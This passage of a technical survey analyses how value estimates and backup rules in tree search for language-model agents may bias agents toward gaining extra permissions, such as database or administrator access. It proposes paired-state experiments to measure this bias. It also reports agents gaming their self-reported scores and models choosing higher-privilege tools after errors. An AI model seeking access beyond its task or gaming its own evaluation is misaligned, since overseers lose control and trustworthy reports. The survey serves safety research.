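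Remaining retries are even harder for the judge to account for, because the prompt doesn't mention the step limit. The judge can count the actions taken so far but not the ones left. Two states can therefore look identical to it even though the form has a 70% chance of success in one and a 91% chance in the other.

The prompt also requires the judge to record a failure if an agent looking for information runs into an error and merely reports it, although the judge may accept an explicit statement that the information isn't available. An agent that stops because it lacks a permission could therefore score lower than one that is still trying to get around the problem.

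#### Small advantages and coarse scores

With three steps left, the 0.017 advantage of getting access first is smaller than the 0.025 increments in the judge's scores.

Coarse scores weaken the preference for access without removing it. Suppose the judge labels each plan either "on track" or "failure", and the probability of "on track" equals the plan's true value, which is 99% for getting access first and 97.3% for the form. After 20 answers about each plan, access scores higher in about 36% of comparisons, the form scores higher in about 11%, and the other 53% are ties.

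Koh and colleagues describe two ways of breaking such ties. In the main text of their paper, a new state replaces the best so far only if it scores strictly higher. In their pseudocode an equal score is enough, so if many unfinished states tie at exactly 0.5, the search would select the one it reached last.

#### How much the judge matters

On the same 200 web tasks, Koh and colleagues kept the agent and the search the same and changed only the value estimate:

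| Value estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, 20 answers | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 answers | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 answers | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own check | 43.5% |

LLaVA, a smaller open model, was at a disadvantage because it could read only the current screenshot. Averaging 20 GPT-4o answers instead of using one added 8.5 points, so a large part of the error in a single answer must be random.

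The benchmark's check gives zero to every unfinished state, even if the agent has gained access that it hasn't yet used. A search guided by this check therefore gives no credit for options, but it still did better than the search guided by the judge. So a search only five steps deep may not need to reward partial progress. But the check also detects a finished task without error, so the search can stop at exactly the right point, and the experiment can't separate this advantage from the effect of ignoring partial progress. None of the tasks varied the agent's access.

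#### Agreement as part of the score

The first score that LATS gives a state is a weighted average of two parts:

$$V(s)=\lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s)$$

$\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is the rating the model gives when prompted as a judge, after reading what the environment returned. $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is a self-consistency score, which is higher for steps the model samples repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues included it because frequently proposed steps tend to be more accurate. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

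The self-consistency term puts rare requests for access at a disadvantage. Suppose SC is an action's share of the samples, and four of five samples are the form while one is a request for access. With $\lambda=0.5$, the judge would have to rate access 0.6 higher than the form to make up for its lower frequency. With $\lambda=0.8$, a lead of 0.15 would be enough.

The same self-consistency term also favours steps that use more access if the model proposes them often. In experiments by Parkinson and colleagues, errors made Qwen3-8B far more likely to choose higher-privilege tools. If the actions it samples shift in the same way after an error, self-consistency would raise the privileged step's score in cases where retrying would be enough.

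Access can also affect the score through reflections, the notes on failed attempts that Zhou and colleagues add to the prompts of both the judge and the proposing model. If a note contains advice to request database access next time, the judge may then treat the request as progress because it follows the advice.

### Learning from past outcomes

An outcome-trained value model learns to score states from the results of earlier attempts instead of relying on the judge's opinion. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) began building one by training an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate expert runs in a web shop, a simulated household and a set of science experiments. The agent then used tree search to explore further tasks. It played several attempts to the end from each new state, and the program averaged their rewards and passed the averages up the tree.

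The researchers then trained a second model to predict these values from the text of an attempt. Training minimised the average squared error over $N$ states:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat V_\theta(s_i)-V(s_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $V(s_i)$ is the value from the search tree and $\hat V_\theta(s_i)$ is the prediction of a model with parameters $\theta$.

The best prediction under squared error is the average outcome among the states that the model can't tell apart. The value model therefore learns how often the agent it was trained on succeeds from a state. Suppose an agent with database access and two steps left uses the access in half of its attempts and wastes both steps in the others. Its chance of success is half of 99%, or about 50%, compared with 91% for an agent that keeps submitting the form. A value model trained on this agent's attempts should rate the state with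 access lower.

Such a model can also learn something about retries, because if the step limit stays the same throughout training, a long record of an unfinished task is a sign that few steps remain. The judge for the web search also has the list of past actions, but it has nothing from which to learn the step limit.

#### Using one agent's record to judge another

A developer may use a value model with an agent other than the one that produced its training data. Xia and colleagues tested this by having their value model choose among five attempts by other language models. For Llama-3-70B, the average score over nine kinds of task rose from 62.4 to 74.9. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average rose from 52.1 to 59.3, but the score on one kind of task, looking up information with tools, fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

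The cause of that drop is unclear. If the original agent handles a permission badly, its value model will underrate that permission for an agent that handles it well. It is just as possible for a careful agent's value model to overrate a permission for a clumsy agent, and a search would then steer the clumsy agent toward access that only a more careful one can use.

These trained values still selected attempts better than a small prompted model did. When Xia and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter model to choose among five attempts, the average score was 52.1, slightly below the 52.7 from a single attempt. Using their trained value model instead gave an average of 61.5.

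#### The average attempt or the best one

Other training targets give options more credit. For *QLASS*, a search that picks each step by its estimated long-term value, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) also explored tasks in a tree but used the best continuation instead of the average:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\max_{a\in C_t}Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

$Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the value of taking step $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $r_t$ is the immediate reward, which is usually zero until the attempt ends. $C_t$ is the set of next steps that the exploration tried, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later success count for less. The researchers then trained a model on these targets using the same squared-error loss.

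An agent's habit of ignoring its database access hardly affects this target. If one explored branch from the access state leads to a successful write, the target is close to 1, even if most attempts waste the access. The target measures what the agent could do if something else chose its steps well, which suits a search. But it also gives lucky successes full credit, and exploring more branches turns up more of them.

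Discounting lowers the value of longer routes. With three steps left, getting access first delays the earliest possible success by one step. If each step of delay multiplies the value of success by $\gamma$, the form has a higher value than the access route once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.977, so a fairly mild discount would reverse the preference for access in this case.

An even more generous rule gives a step the label 1 if *any* of the rollouts that follow it succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *AgentPRM*, with 16 rollouts per step, as a comparison for their own method. With that many rollouts, a state from which one attempt in ten succeeds gets the label 1 about 81% of the time, and a state from which nine in ten succeed gets it practically every time. The label reflects whether success is possible more than how likely it is, so extra permissions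 that give a small chance of success would raise it almost as much as permissions that make success reliable.

#### Access that only coincides with success

A value model can also give higher estimates to states where the agent has more access, even if that access did not help. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 states. The agent had administrator access in 200 of them, always near the end of an attempt that was already going well, and 180 of those attempts succeeded. It had no such access in the other 800, and 400 of those attempts succeeded. A model that uses only this feature would predict a 90% chance of success with access and 50% without it, even if the access made no difference.

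A model that also takes into account how much of the task is complete could avoid the mistake, provided the data include states with access but little progress. Without such states, "access is valuable" and "being nearly finished is valuable" fit the data equally well. The model would then overrate an agent that gets administrator access on its first step, which would steer the search toward getting that access early. Krakovna and Kramar described the same problem for goals rather than scores.

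Lin and colleagues describe a run that shows the usual pattern of such values. An agent in a simulated household had to cool a lettuce and put it on a countertop. The values rose gradually from step to step, then split sharply at the fifth, where cooling the lettuce in the fridge got a very high value and closing the fridge got 0.10. An accurate estimate should rise as success gets closer, so anything that tends to appear late in successful attempts will appear alongside high values, whether or not it helped.

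#### What the scores respond to

The closest thing to a direct test of what such a model responds to is an experiment by Xia and colleagues, who removed parts of the text that their value model reads. They averaged scores over nine kinds of task:

| Text available to the value model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Thoughts, actions and earlier results | 61.5 |
| Also the result of the latest action | 62.0 |
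| Without any results | 61.2 |
| Without the agent's written thoughts | 61.1 |
| Actions only | 58.3 |

They conclude that the model relies mainly on the actions, though the extent varied by task. With actions alone, the score on maze tasks fell from 80 to 44, while the score on looking up information with tools was slightly higher than with the full text.

Their standard version leaves out the result of the latest action. If the agent has just requested database access, the score is the same whether the system granted or refused the request. The model can take the outcome into account only after the next step. Until then, the score depends on how similar requests turned out in training.

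A poor estimate can do more damage in a wider search, which reaches more of the states that the estimate overrates. In the web shop, Xi and colleagues used a score trained only on complete attempts to guide a very small agent. The agent succeeded in 19.5% of tasks when the search kept two states at a time and tried two candidates from each, but in only 8.0% when it kept eight and tried eight from each. With their own value model, success rose from 30.5% to 62.5% over the same range. These results concern estimation errors in general, because the web shop has no permissions for the agent to gain.

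### Scoring progress instead of position

Some estimates score how much a step improves the agent's chances of success. Xi and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a web agent that has to log in before it can post a comment, even though going to the login page takes it away from the page where it will comment. Logging in gains the agent access, so this method is meant to credit some steps that gain access.

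An exact estimate of the chance of success would credit the login anyway, since the agent can post the comment only after logging in. The progress term in AgentPRM helps the model learn such estimates more accurately. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(M_t-\hat Q_t\bigr)^2\Bigr]+\beta\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl((M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $M_t$ is the model's prediction for step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ is its target. The first part penalises errors in the predicted chance of success, and the second penalises errors in how that chance changes from one step to the next. Xi and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight by setting $\beta=1$. The target for the last step is the actual result, and targets for earlier steps mix this result with the model's own current predictions.

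The second part of the loss should discourage jumps in predicted value that the targets don't support. Suppose the targets show a 90% chance of success both before and after the agent gets access. If the model predicts 90% before and 100% after, the jump adds 0.01 to the second part. If it predicts 100% for both, the second part adds nothing, and only the first part penalises the error. Training would therefore discourage the model from raising its estimate just because the agent got access, but only if the training attempts include cases in which access made no difference.

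During search, AgentPRM ranks steps by the predicted chance of success, not by how much each step changes that chance. A step that gains useful access therefore scores well because success is more likely from the resulting state, as it would under any other accurate estimate.

#### When the score is the improvement itself

A search could also rank steps directly by their advantage, which is

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

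This measure of progress takes the chance of success after step $a$ and subtracts $V^\pi(s)$, the average chance over the steps the model might take from the same state. The subtraction lowers the score of every candidate step from that state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Suppose the agent has three steps left, and the model submits the form 95% of the time and requests access 5% of the time. The average chance of success is about 97.4%. Requesting access is 1.6 points better than average and submitting the form is 0.1 points worse, so requesting access still counts as progress.

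Across different states, the ranking can change. Suppose the search compares two states with two steps left:

- Without access, the model is equally likely to resubmit the form, which gives a 91% chance of success, or to waste a step on a useless note, which leaves 70%. The average is 80.5%, so resubmitting has an advantage of 10.5 points.
- With access, the model always writes to the database. The chance of success is 99%, and so is the average, so the advantage is zero.

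A search that ranks these steps by their chance of success continues with the database, while one that ranks them by advantage resubmits the form. The advantage score gives no credit for access the agent already has, because that access raises the average as much as it raises the value of the individual step. Resubmitting the form has the higher advantage because the model often does something worse in that state, not because the score rewards caution. On another task, the same effect could favour a privileged step.

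The effect also depends on how the search combines scores. If it adds up the advantages along a path, and each step's outcome is deterministic, most of the terms cancel. The sum is the value at the end of the path minus the value at the root. The root is the same for every path, so the search again ranks paths by value, with full credit for any access gained on the way.

#### Progress read from a model's training

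In 2026, Oh, Li and colleagues, in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, showed how to get a progress score without training a separate value model. Many developers train an agent by reinforcement learning while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. Oh and colleagues proved that, if this training reaches its optimum, then

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

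where $\pi^*$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. The values on the right take the penalty into account. A step scores well if training made it more likely.

This makes the score for access depend closely on what training rewarded. If training doubled the probability of requesting access in some state, the request scores $\beta\ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. If training cut the probability from 5% to 1%, it scores about $-1.61\beta$. An agent that earned rewards only for finished tasks might therefore have a progress score that favours access, while one that lost reward for unneeded access might have a score that penalises it.

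Oh and colleagues used the score to choose among eight complete attempts, not to guide a tree search. With Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time across four sets of agent tasks, compared with 54.7% for an average attempt and 67.5% for a perfect choice. They picked the best way of combining the scores for each task, which probably inflates the main results, although they report that one fixed method also beat the alternatives.

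In one example, an airline agent correctly refused to cancel a reservation because the airline's rules did not allow it. The progress score was positive for most of the words about the relevant rules. One example can't establish a pattern, but this one shows that an agent can receive a positive progress score for declining to use its authority.

Developers rarely publish the exact reference model, so an outsider has to use a substitute. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Oh and colleagues used the score to choose among 128 attempts for each of 64 starting positions. The score always picked a successful attempt when it was computed with the true reference model, but it beat a random choice by only 4.1 points when computed with the publicly available base model. Xia and colleagues had also tried a score based on a ratio of two models' probabilities. It averaged 54.7 on their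 nine kinds of task, against 61.5 for the value model trained on search trees.

### Mobility in chess

Games provide more direct evidence that a learned score can respond to the number of options. Chess programmers have long written rules that award points for mobility, roughly the number of squares a side's pieces can reach. AlphaZero had no such rule. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined how well human chess concepts predicted the values AlphaZero gave to positions. Material was the main predictor early in training, and mobility and king safety became important later.

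A score trained only on wins and losses can therefore come to track how many moves are available. Mobile pieces do help to win games, so this doesn't mean that AlphaZero overrated mobility. The result fits claim (a), that options have real value, better than claim (b), that the score exaggerates it. The rules of chess are fixed, whereas a new permission changes what an agent's environment allows. No one appears to have run this kind of analysis on value estimates for language-model agents.

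### A test with paired states

A direct test would compare pairs of states that differ only in permissions. An experimenter could pause a task such as the manager change with two steps left and make two copies, giving the agent database credentials in only one. The task, earlier steps and tool list would be the same in both, so the length of the tool list, which can itself affect success, would not skew the comparison.

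The experimenter would then score both states with a prompted judge and with value models trained on different targets. To measure the true values, the same agent would play many attempts from each state. For a state $s$ and its copy $s^+$ with the extra permission, the bias toward the permission is

$$B=\bigl[\hat V(s^+)-\hat V(s)\bigr]-\bigl[V^{\pi}(s^+)-V^{\pi}(s)\bigr]$$

The second bracket measures how much the permission actually helps, so it tests claim (a). A positive $B$ means the score has risen by more than the chance of success, which supports claim (b).

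The scores need calibration before the experimenter subtracts success rates from them, because a judge that follows the web-search prompt gives an unfinished state at most 0.5, even if success is certain. The experimenter could calibrate them by measuring the success rate that usually goes with each score in other states, where access doesn't vary. If the value model was trained on the best continuation, the agent should also choose its steps by that model's scores during the attempts.

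The wording can also affect the score, so the experimenter could vary separately whether the agent has the permission and whether the text announces it. If the agent is given real credentials but the text is unchanged, an estimate based only on the text stays the same and misses any benefit. If the text announces a permission the agent lacks, any rise in the score is a response to the words alone. Varying the actual and stated step limits separately would test whether the scores respond to retries.

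Progress scores require a slightly different experimental design, because they rate a step and subtract the value of the state it starts from. The experimenter could compare two requests made in the same state, one for database access and one for an equally powerful permission unrelated to the task. A good progress score should credit only the database request, and only if that access helps with the task.

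Measuring small benefits would take many attempts. About 110 attempts from each state would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 91% and 99% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 97.3% and 99% would take about 1,000 from each state. It would be more efficient to pool many tasks in which the ordinary route always works and the permission adds nothing. On those tasks, any consistent rise in the score when the permission is added is an error in favour of access.

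## How backups and noisy scores treat states with many choices

A search can favour or avoid states with many choices because of how it combines scores, even when every score is right on average. The backup rule determines how much a state's weaker continuations lower its value. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, and a state with more continuations has more chances to produce such a score.

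### Averaging the children or taking the best

Suppose a search compares two states, W and N. State W has five children (states one step further on). One has an 80% chance of success and the other four have 20% each. State N has a single child with a 60% chance. If the search gives each state the score of its best child, W ranks higher, with 0.8 to N's 0.6. If it averages the children's scores instead, N ranks higher, with 0.6 to W's 0.32. The children's scores are exact in both cases, so the ranking changes only because of the backup rule.

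Whether to average or take the maximum depends on how the agent will choose its next step. An agent that recognises the good step and takes it has an 80% chance from W, while one that picks among the five at random has 32%. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) compares both rules with the best achievable value. Averaging underestimates that value, and taking the maximum overestimates it when the estimates contain errors.

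The same reversal can happen in the manager change. Suppose the agent has one step left. With database access, the model proposes the direct write and four administrator tools that can't change the manager. Without access, it proposes only the form. Taking the maximum scores the state with access higher (0.9 against 0.7), but taking the mean scores it lower (0.18 against 0.7). An averaging search can therefore avoid access that would help, and this effect grows with the number of irrelevant tools that come with the access.

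The mean changes from 0.32 as the search continues, because UCT sends more visits to children that have scored well and the mean counts every visit. The table shows what happens to W if each visit to a child returns its exact value, the search tries every child once before repeating any, and the exploration weight is 1, as in LATS.

| Visits to W | Visits to its best child | Score of W |
|---|---|---|
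| 5 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 17 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.56 |
| 61 | 41 | 0.60 |

W overtakes N only on its 61st visit. Zhou and colleagues gave LATS only 30 to 50 attempts per task for the whole tree, and 8 on programming problems. A standard UCT search of that size would still rank W below N when it stopped.

Unlike in standard UCT, rollouts in LATS follow the judge's highest scores, which helps W. If those scores are accurate, the first few attempts all go through W's good child, and their results average 0.8. W is at a disadvantage only if the scores don't distinguish between its children, because the early attempts are then spread among them more or less at random.

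In LATS, one failed attempt at a pass-or-fail task halves a state's first score, whether the state has four untried steps left or none. The UCT bonus doesn't depend on the number of untried steps either. After a failure, the remaining alternatives therefore count in a state's favour only through the judge's first score.

On the question-answering task, LATS's accuracy rose from 58% with three candidates per state to 63% with five and 65% with ten. But LATS had a perfect check on each answer, so these figures don't show how errors in judging whether the task is done would affect a wider search.

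The tree search for web agents by Koh and colleagues sends the agent to the highest-scoring state it has found, which has the same effect as a maximum backup. It doesn't average scores, so a state's bad children use up some of the search budget but never lower that state's score.

There are also rules between the two. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a power mean, which gives a state with $K$ children the score

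$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{T_i}{n}\,\bar X_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the average score of child $i$, $T_i$ is its number of visits and $n$ is the total. Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary mean, and a very large $p$ gives the maximum. If all five children of W have had equally many visits, W scores 0.40 with $p=2$, 0.58 with $p=5$ and 0.61 with $p=6$. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking of W and N by changing $p$ from 5 to 6. Researchers still use this rule, for example in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026).

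### Why the highest score is usually too high

Now suppose that all of a state's children are equally good and that the judge scores each with an independent random error. The errors average zero, but the child with the highest score is probably one that the judge overrated. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score exceeds the true value by the following average amounts:

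| Equally good children | Average excess | With $\sigma=0.07$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.13 |

Thrun and Schwartz described this problem in reinforcement learning in 1993. Smith and Winkler called it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

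An error of 0.07 is realistic for the judge in the web search. If its 20 answers are independent, and a fifth are "failure", three fifths "on track" and a fifth "success", their average has a standard deviation of 0.07. With five children, the resulting excess is 0.081. In the manager change, already having database access with two steps left has a true value of 0.08, and getting access first with three steps left gains only 0.017. Random error alone could therefore outweigh the real advantage of access, or create an apparent advantage where there is none.

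The error is much larger when a search queries the judge only once per state. With the same mix of answers and five equally good children, the highest score among them exceeds the true value by 0.34 on average.

If the search uses a maximum backup, these errors favour a state with more children even when all the children are equally good. For example, if one state has five children and another has one, each of the six children is equally likely to have the highest score, so the state with five children gets the higher value five times out of six. This holds however small the errors are, as long as there are no ties.

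A mean backup has no such bias, because positive and negative errors cancel. Averaging five independent scores reduces the random error to less than half. But the mean also lowers W's value because of its four poor children, so neither rule is neutral about the number of choices.

The excess is smaller when the children really do differ in quality, because the top score then partly reflects a better state. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. If true values vary around their average with standard deviation $s$ and the errors are independent, it simplifies to

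$$\text{average excess}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\;\kappa_n$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the multiple of σ in the table, such as 1.16 for five children. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the excess for five children falls from 0.081 to 0.058. If they vary twice as much, it falls to 0.036.

Hu and Tang tested the idea on language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 256 questions, which give a more precise score, the excess was 1 to 5 points. These loops reuse the same questions in every round, so some of the excess builds up over successive rounds.

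### When the errors favour more options

Most published searches limit the number of children per state, usually to five in LATS and the web search, which removes much of this advantage. If a state with access and a state without it each have five equally good children, both scores are too high by 1.16σ on average, so the errors favour neither state. They favour the state with more options only if it gets more separate scores than the other.

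This can happen when the model has fewer different steps to propose. The web search keeps only distinct actions, so a page has only three children if the model proposes only three distinct actions. With $\sigma=0.07$, a state with five children has an advantage of 0.022 over a state with three, which is slightly more than the real gain from getting access first with three steps left.

This wouldn't necessarily happen in LATS. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, each of the five samples becomes a child, even if several contain the same step, so five copies of the form submission would get five scores. If the judge's errors differ from copy to copy, the state without access has as many chances of a lucky score as the state with access.

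A state can also get more scores because the search explores further below it. Suppose a web search agent's tree has 20 scored states, all equally good, with 15 following a request for access and 5 following a form submission. The highest score is then in the access branch 75% of the time. The cap on children doesn't prevent this, because it limits the candidates from each state but not the number of states explored in each branch.

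Best-first search explores the branch with higher scores first, so a branch that gets a lucky score early has more chances to get another. Chance alone would help the access branch no more often than the form branch. But if the judge treats a granted request as progress, the search will explore the access branch first more often, and later random errors will add to that advantage.

Errors that siblings share reduce the effect. The children of one state have the same history up to the last step, so an error in how the judge interprets the task will probably bias all their scores in the same direction. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.081 to 0.058. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to each candidate. Part of the rest arose because they compared every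 candidate with the same current version, so the figure for sibling states could well be different.

A shared error can still favour states with more access if the error depends on access. For example, if the scorer gave a fixed bonus to states with administrator rights, taking the mean or maximum of the child scores would not remove it. The bonus would affect the search even if every state had exactly one child.

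### What happens as guided search grows

Research on mathematical reasoning shows that scoring errors can make searches fail. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling. Beam search works on several partial solutions at once. At each step it generates candidates for the next line, scores them with a trained model called a verifier, and keeps the few with the highest scores. Repeated sampling writes the same number of complete solutions independently. A problem counted as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct.

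With one finished solution per problem, guided search was clearly better, and one version led by more than 20 points on school-level problems. By 16 solutions that version had fallen behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On harder competition problems, a search with an outcome-trained verifier fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the scoring. They completed partial solutions several times to see which could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the search had at some step generated one or more workable candidates and then discarded them all.

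The experiment most relevant to states with many choices kept eight parallel solutions and increased the number of candidates they were selected from. This did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. In a separate test of the first selection, larger sets of candidates contained a workable one for more problems, but the verifier became little better, or even worse, at keeping it. Sampling candidates with probability proportional to a function of their scores, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones, made good selections more common.

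The disadvantage was also greater on unfamiliar problems. On one difficulty level, search with an outcome-trained verifier trailed repeated sampling by 19.3 points when training had included problems of that level, and by 25.8 points when it had not. If states with unusual permissions are rare in an agent's training data, scores may also be least reliable in those states, though nobody has tested this.

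These comparisons count a success if any of the 32 solutions is correct, which favours repeated sampling because independent solutions are more varied. A user who needs one answer would still have to identify the correct one. The measure is more appropriate for an agent that can check its own result, as LATS could in the question-answering experiments, because one success is enough.

#### A theorem about dead ends

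In August 2026, Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, proved a lower limit on how often such a search goes wrong. They consider a search that always continues from the highest-scoring candidate. Some candidates are workable, meaning that they can still lead to the right answer, and the rest are dead ends. If $N_+$ candidates are workable and $N_-$ are dead ends, then for any cutoff $\lambda$

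$$\Pr(\text{dead end chosen})\ge\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_+}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_-}\right]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Gamma$ is the largest lead any workable candidate has over any dead end before random error is added. The first factor is the probability that no workable candidate has an error above $\lambda$. The second is the probability that at least one dead end has an error large enough to overcome the lead and still outscore every workable candidate.

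Suppose one workable candidate leads every dead end by $2\sigma$. By the theorem, the failure rate is at least 2.5% with one dead end, 8% with four and 21% with sixteen. This bound is conservative, since the actual rate with one dead end is about 8%.

The failures also compound, so if at least 8% of searches fail at each step, at most about two thirds survive five steps. Generating more candidates helps when the model might otherwise produce none that work, but it also adds dead ends that might get a lucky score. Keeping several candidates at each step makes failure less likely, because several dead ends must then outscore every workable candidate.

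For an agent, administrator tools that can't do the task would be dead ends of this kind. They can raise a state's score by adding more chances of a lucky estimate, while making the agent less likely to choose the right next step. This is an inference from the theorem, which Joo and Klabjan apply only to mathematics. Their proof also assumes independent, normally distributed errors, which they say doesn't cover every kind of scoring error.

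Their experiments are less discouraging than the theorem. Increasing the budget of ordinary guided search from 16 solutions to 64 raised its accuracy in all eight combinations of model and problem set. On 500 competition problems, for example, a small Qwen model improved from 72.4% to 76.6%. Writing complete solutions and choosing the best was slightly more accurate at both budgets, at 75.2% and 76.8%. Guided search can therefore improve with a larger budget even when a simpler method does better with the same number of solutions.

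#### Scores at the end of a solution

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested several kinds of search on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Every search used the same 7-billion-parameter model and a verifier trained to score individual steps.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions | 72.7% |
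| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The verifier's scores were less informative earlier in a solution, with a correlation with final-answer correctness of about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search, which averaged only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches. Greedy best-first search, which relied on the scores of unfinished solutions, did far worse.

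The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backup rule, because greedy best-first search stopped at the first finished solution it reached, while the other searches finished about as many solutions as best-of-8 did. But an early score for database access, given before the agent has used it, is the kind that was least reliable here.

### Evidence from agents

Larger searches have helped agents in some experiments and hurt them in others. In Koh and colleagues' search on web tasks, success rose with the number of scored states, so the additional exploration helped more than any extra scoring errors hurt. In the web shop, success fell when Xi and colleagues widened a search that used a score trained only on complete attempts.

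The agent results closest to the mathematics results come from machine-learning research, where agents write code to train a model, measure how well it predicts held-back data, and develop the most promising versions further. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by Toledo and colleagues on competition tasks. Choosing each agent's final submission by its true test score, instead of the validation score that had guided the search, increased the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. So the search had often found a better solution than the one it selected.

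Some misleading scores came from bugs that inflated results and from lucky splits of the data. Others came from agents gaming their self-reported scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed the agents' control over scoring, used the same data split for every candidate, and kept separate data for the final choice. With these and other changes, their agents kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of search. The researchers attribute the decline in earlier systems to noisy evaluation, not to agents memorising the data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also starts from the view that repeated selection could in principle produce a large gap between validation and true performance, but that something about ordinary research keeps the gap small.

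None of these experiments shows whether noisy scores favour states with more permissions. In *AIRA2*, every agent worked in an isolated container where it appeared to have full administrator rights, so that it could install whatever software it needed. Because all candidates had the same access, the search could not prefer those with more.

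## Retries, resets and steps that cannot be undone

A search can try several actions from one state only if the program can return the environment to that state between tries. Each reset allows another try, as a new branch from the same state, without using any of the agent's steps. Without a reset, an agent whose form submission fails can submit the form again only if it has steps left and the failure did no lasting damage. That retry adds a step to the same branch.

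### How a program goes back

LATS mostly returns to an earlier state the way Tree of Thoughts does, by reusing the earlier text. This restores everything only when the text is the whole state. Zhou and colleagues say that one of the method's two main limitations is its assumption that an agent can return to earlier states.

Koh and colleagues reset the website and replay the recorded steps instead of using the browser's back button, which can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. Replaying assumes that the same step from the same page always has the same result. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a different method, used in software engineering, in which the SWE-Search system stores versions of the code in a tree, much as programmers do with git.

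Wei and colleagues point out that depth-first, best-first and Monte Carlo tree search all rely on undoing actions. This largely confines them to simulated settings, because nobody can undo a sent email, a financial trade or a dose of medicine.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which a program can always cut back, and the outside world, which it can restore only in part. Text removed from the context can still affect the agent's decisions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of seven families of open models in which the server kept its internal calculations from an abandoned branch after the branch's text had left the prompt. These calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

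### What free resets do to scores

Suppose a step works with probability $p$ and the search makes $c$ independent tries, with a reset after each failure. The search finds at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^c$, the same formula as for rare proposals. If the program then has to carry out the step once in the world, it succeeds only with probability $p$. For example, if submitting the form works 70% of the time, a search with five tries has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one success, but a single real submission still has only a 70% chance of working.

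This gap appears when the real system fails at random and the search either runs in a test copy or resets before it commits. It doesn't appear if LATS is acting on the real system, because its first success completes the task and nothing has to be repeated. On the sites that Koh and colleagues used, repeating a successful path should lead to the same page, so the gap shouldn't appear there either.

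In that case, resets can hide the value of having options. Suppose that the agent in the manager change could also use a bulk import, which works half the time and locks the record if it fails:

| Plan | Real chance of success | At least one success in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk import, no second chance | 50% | 96.9% |
| Form, one step left | 70% | 99.8% |
| Database write, one step left | 90% | 99.999% |
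| Form, two steps left | 91% | 99.999% |

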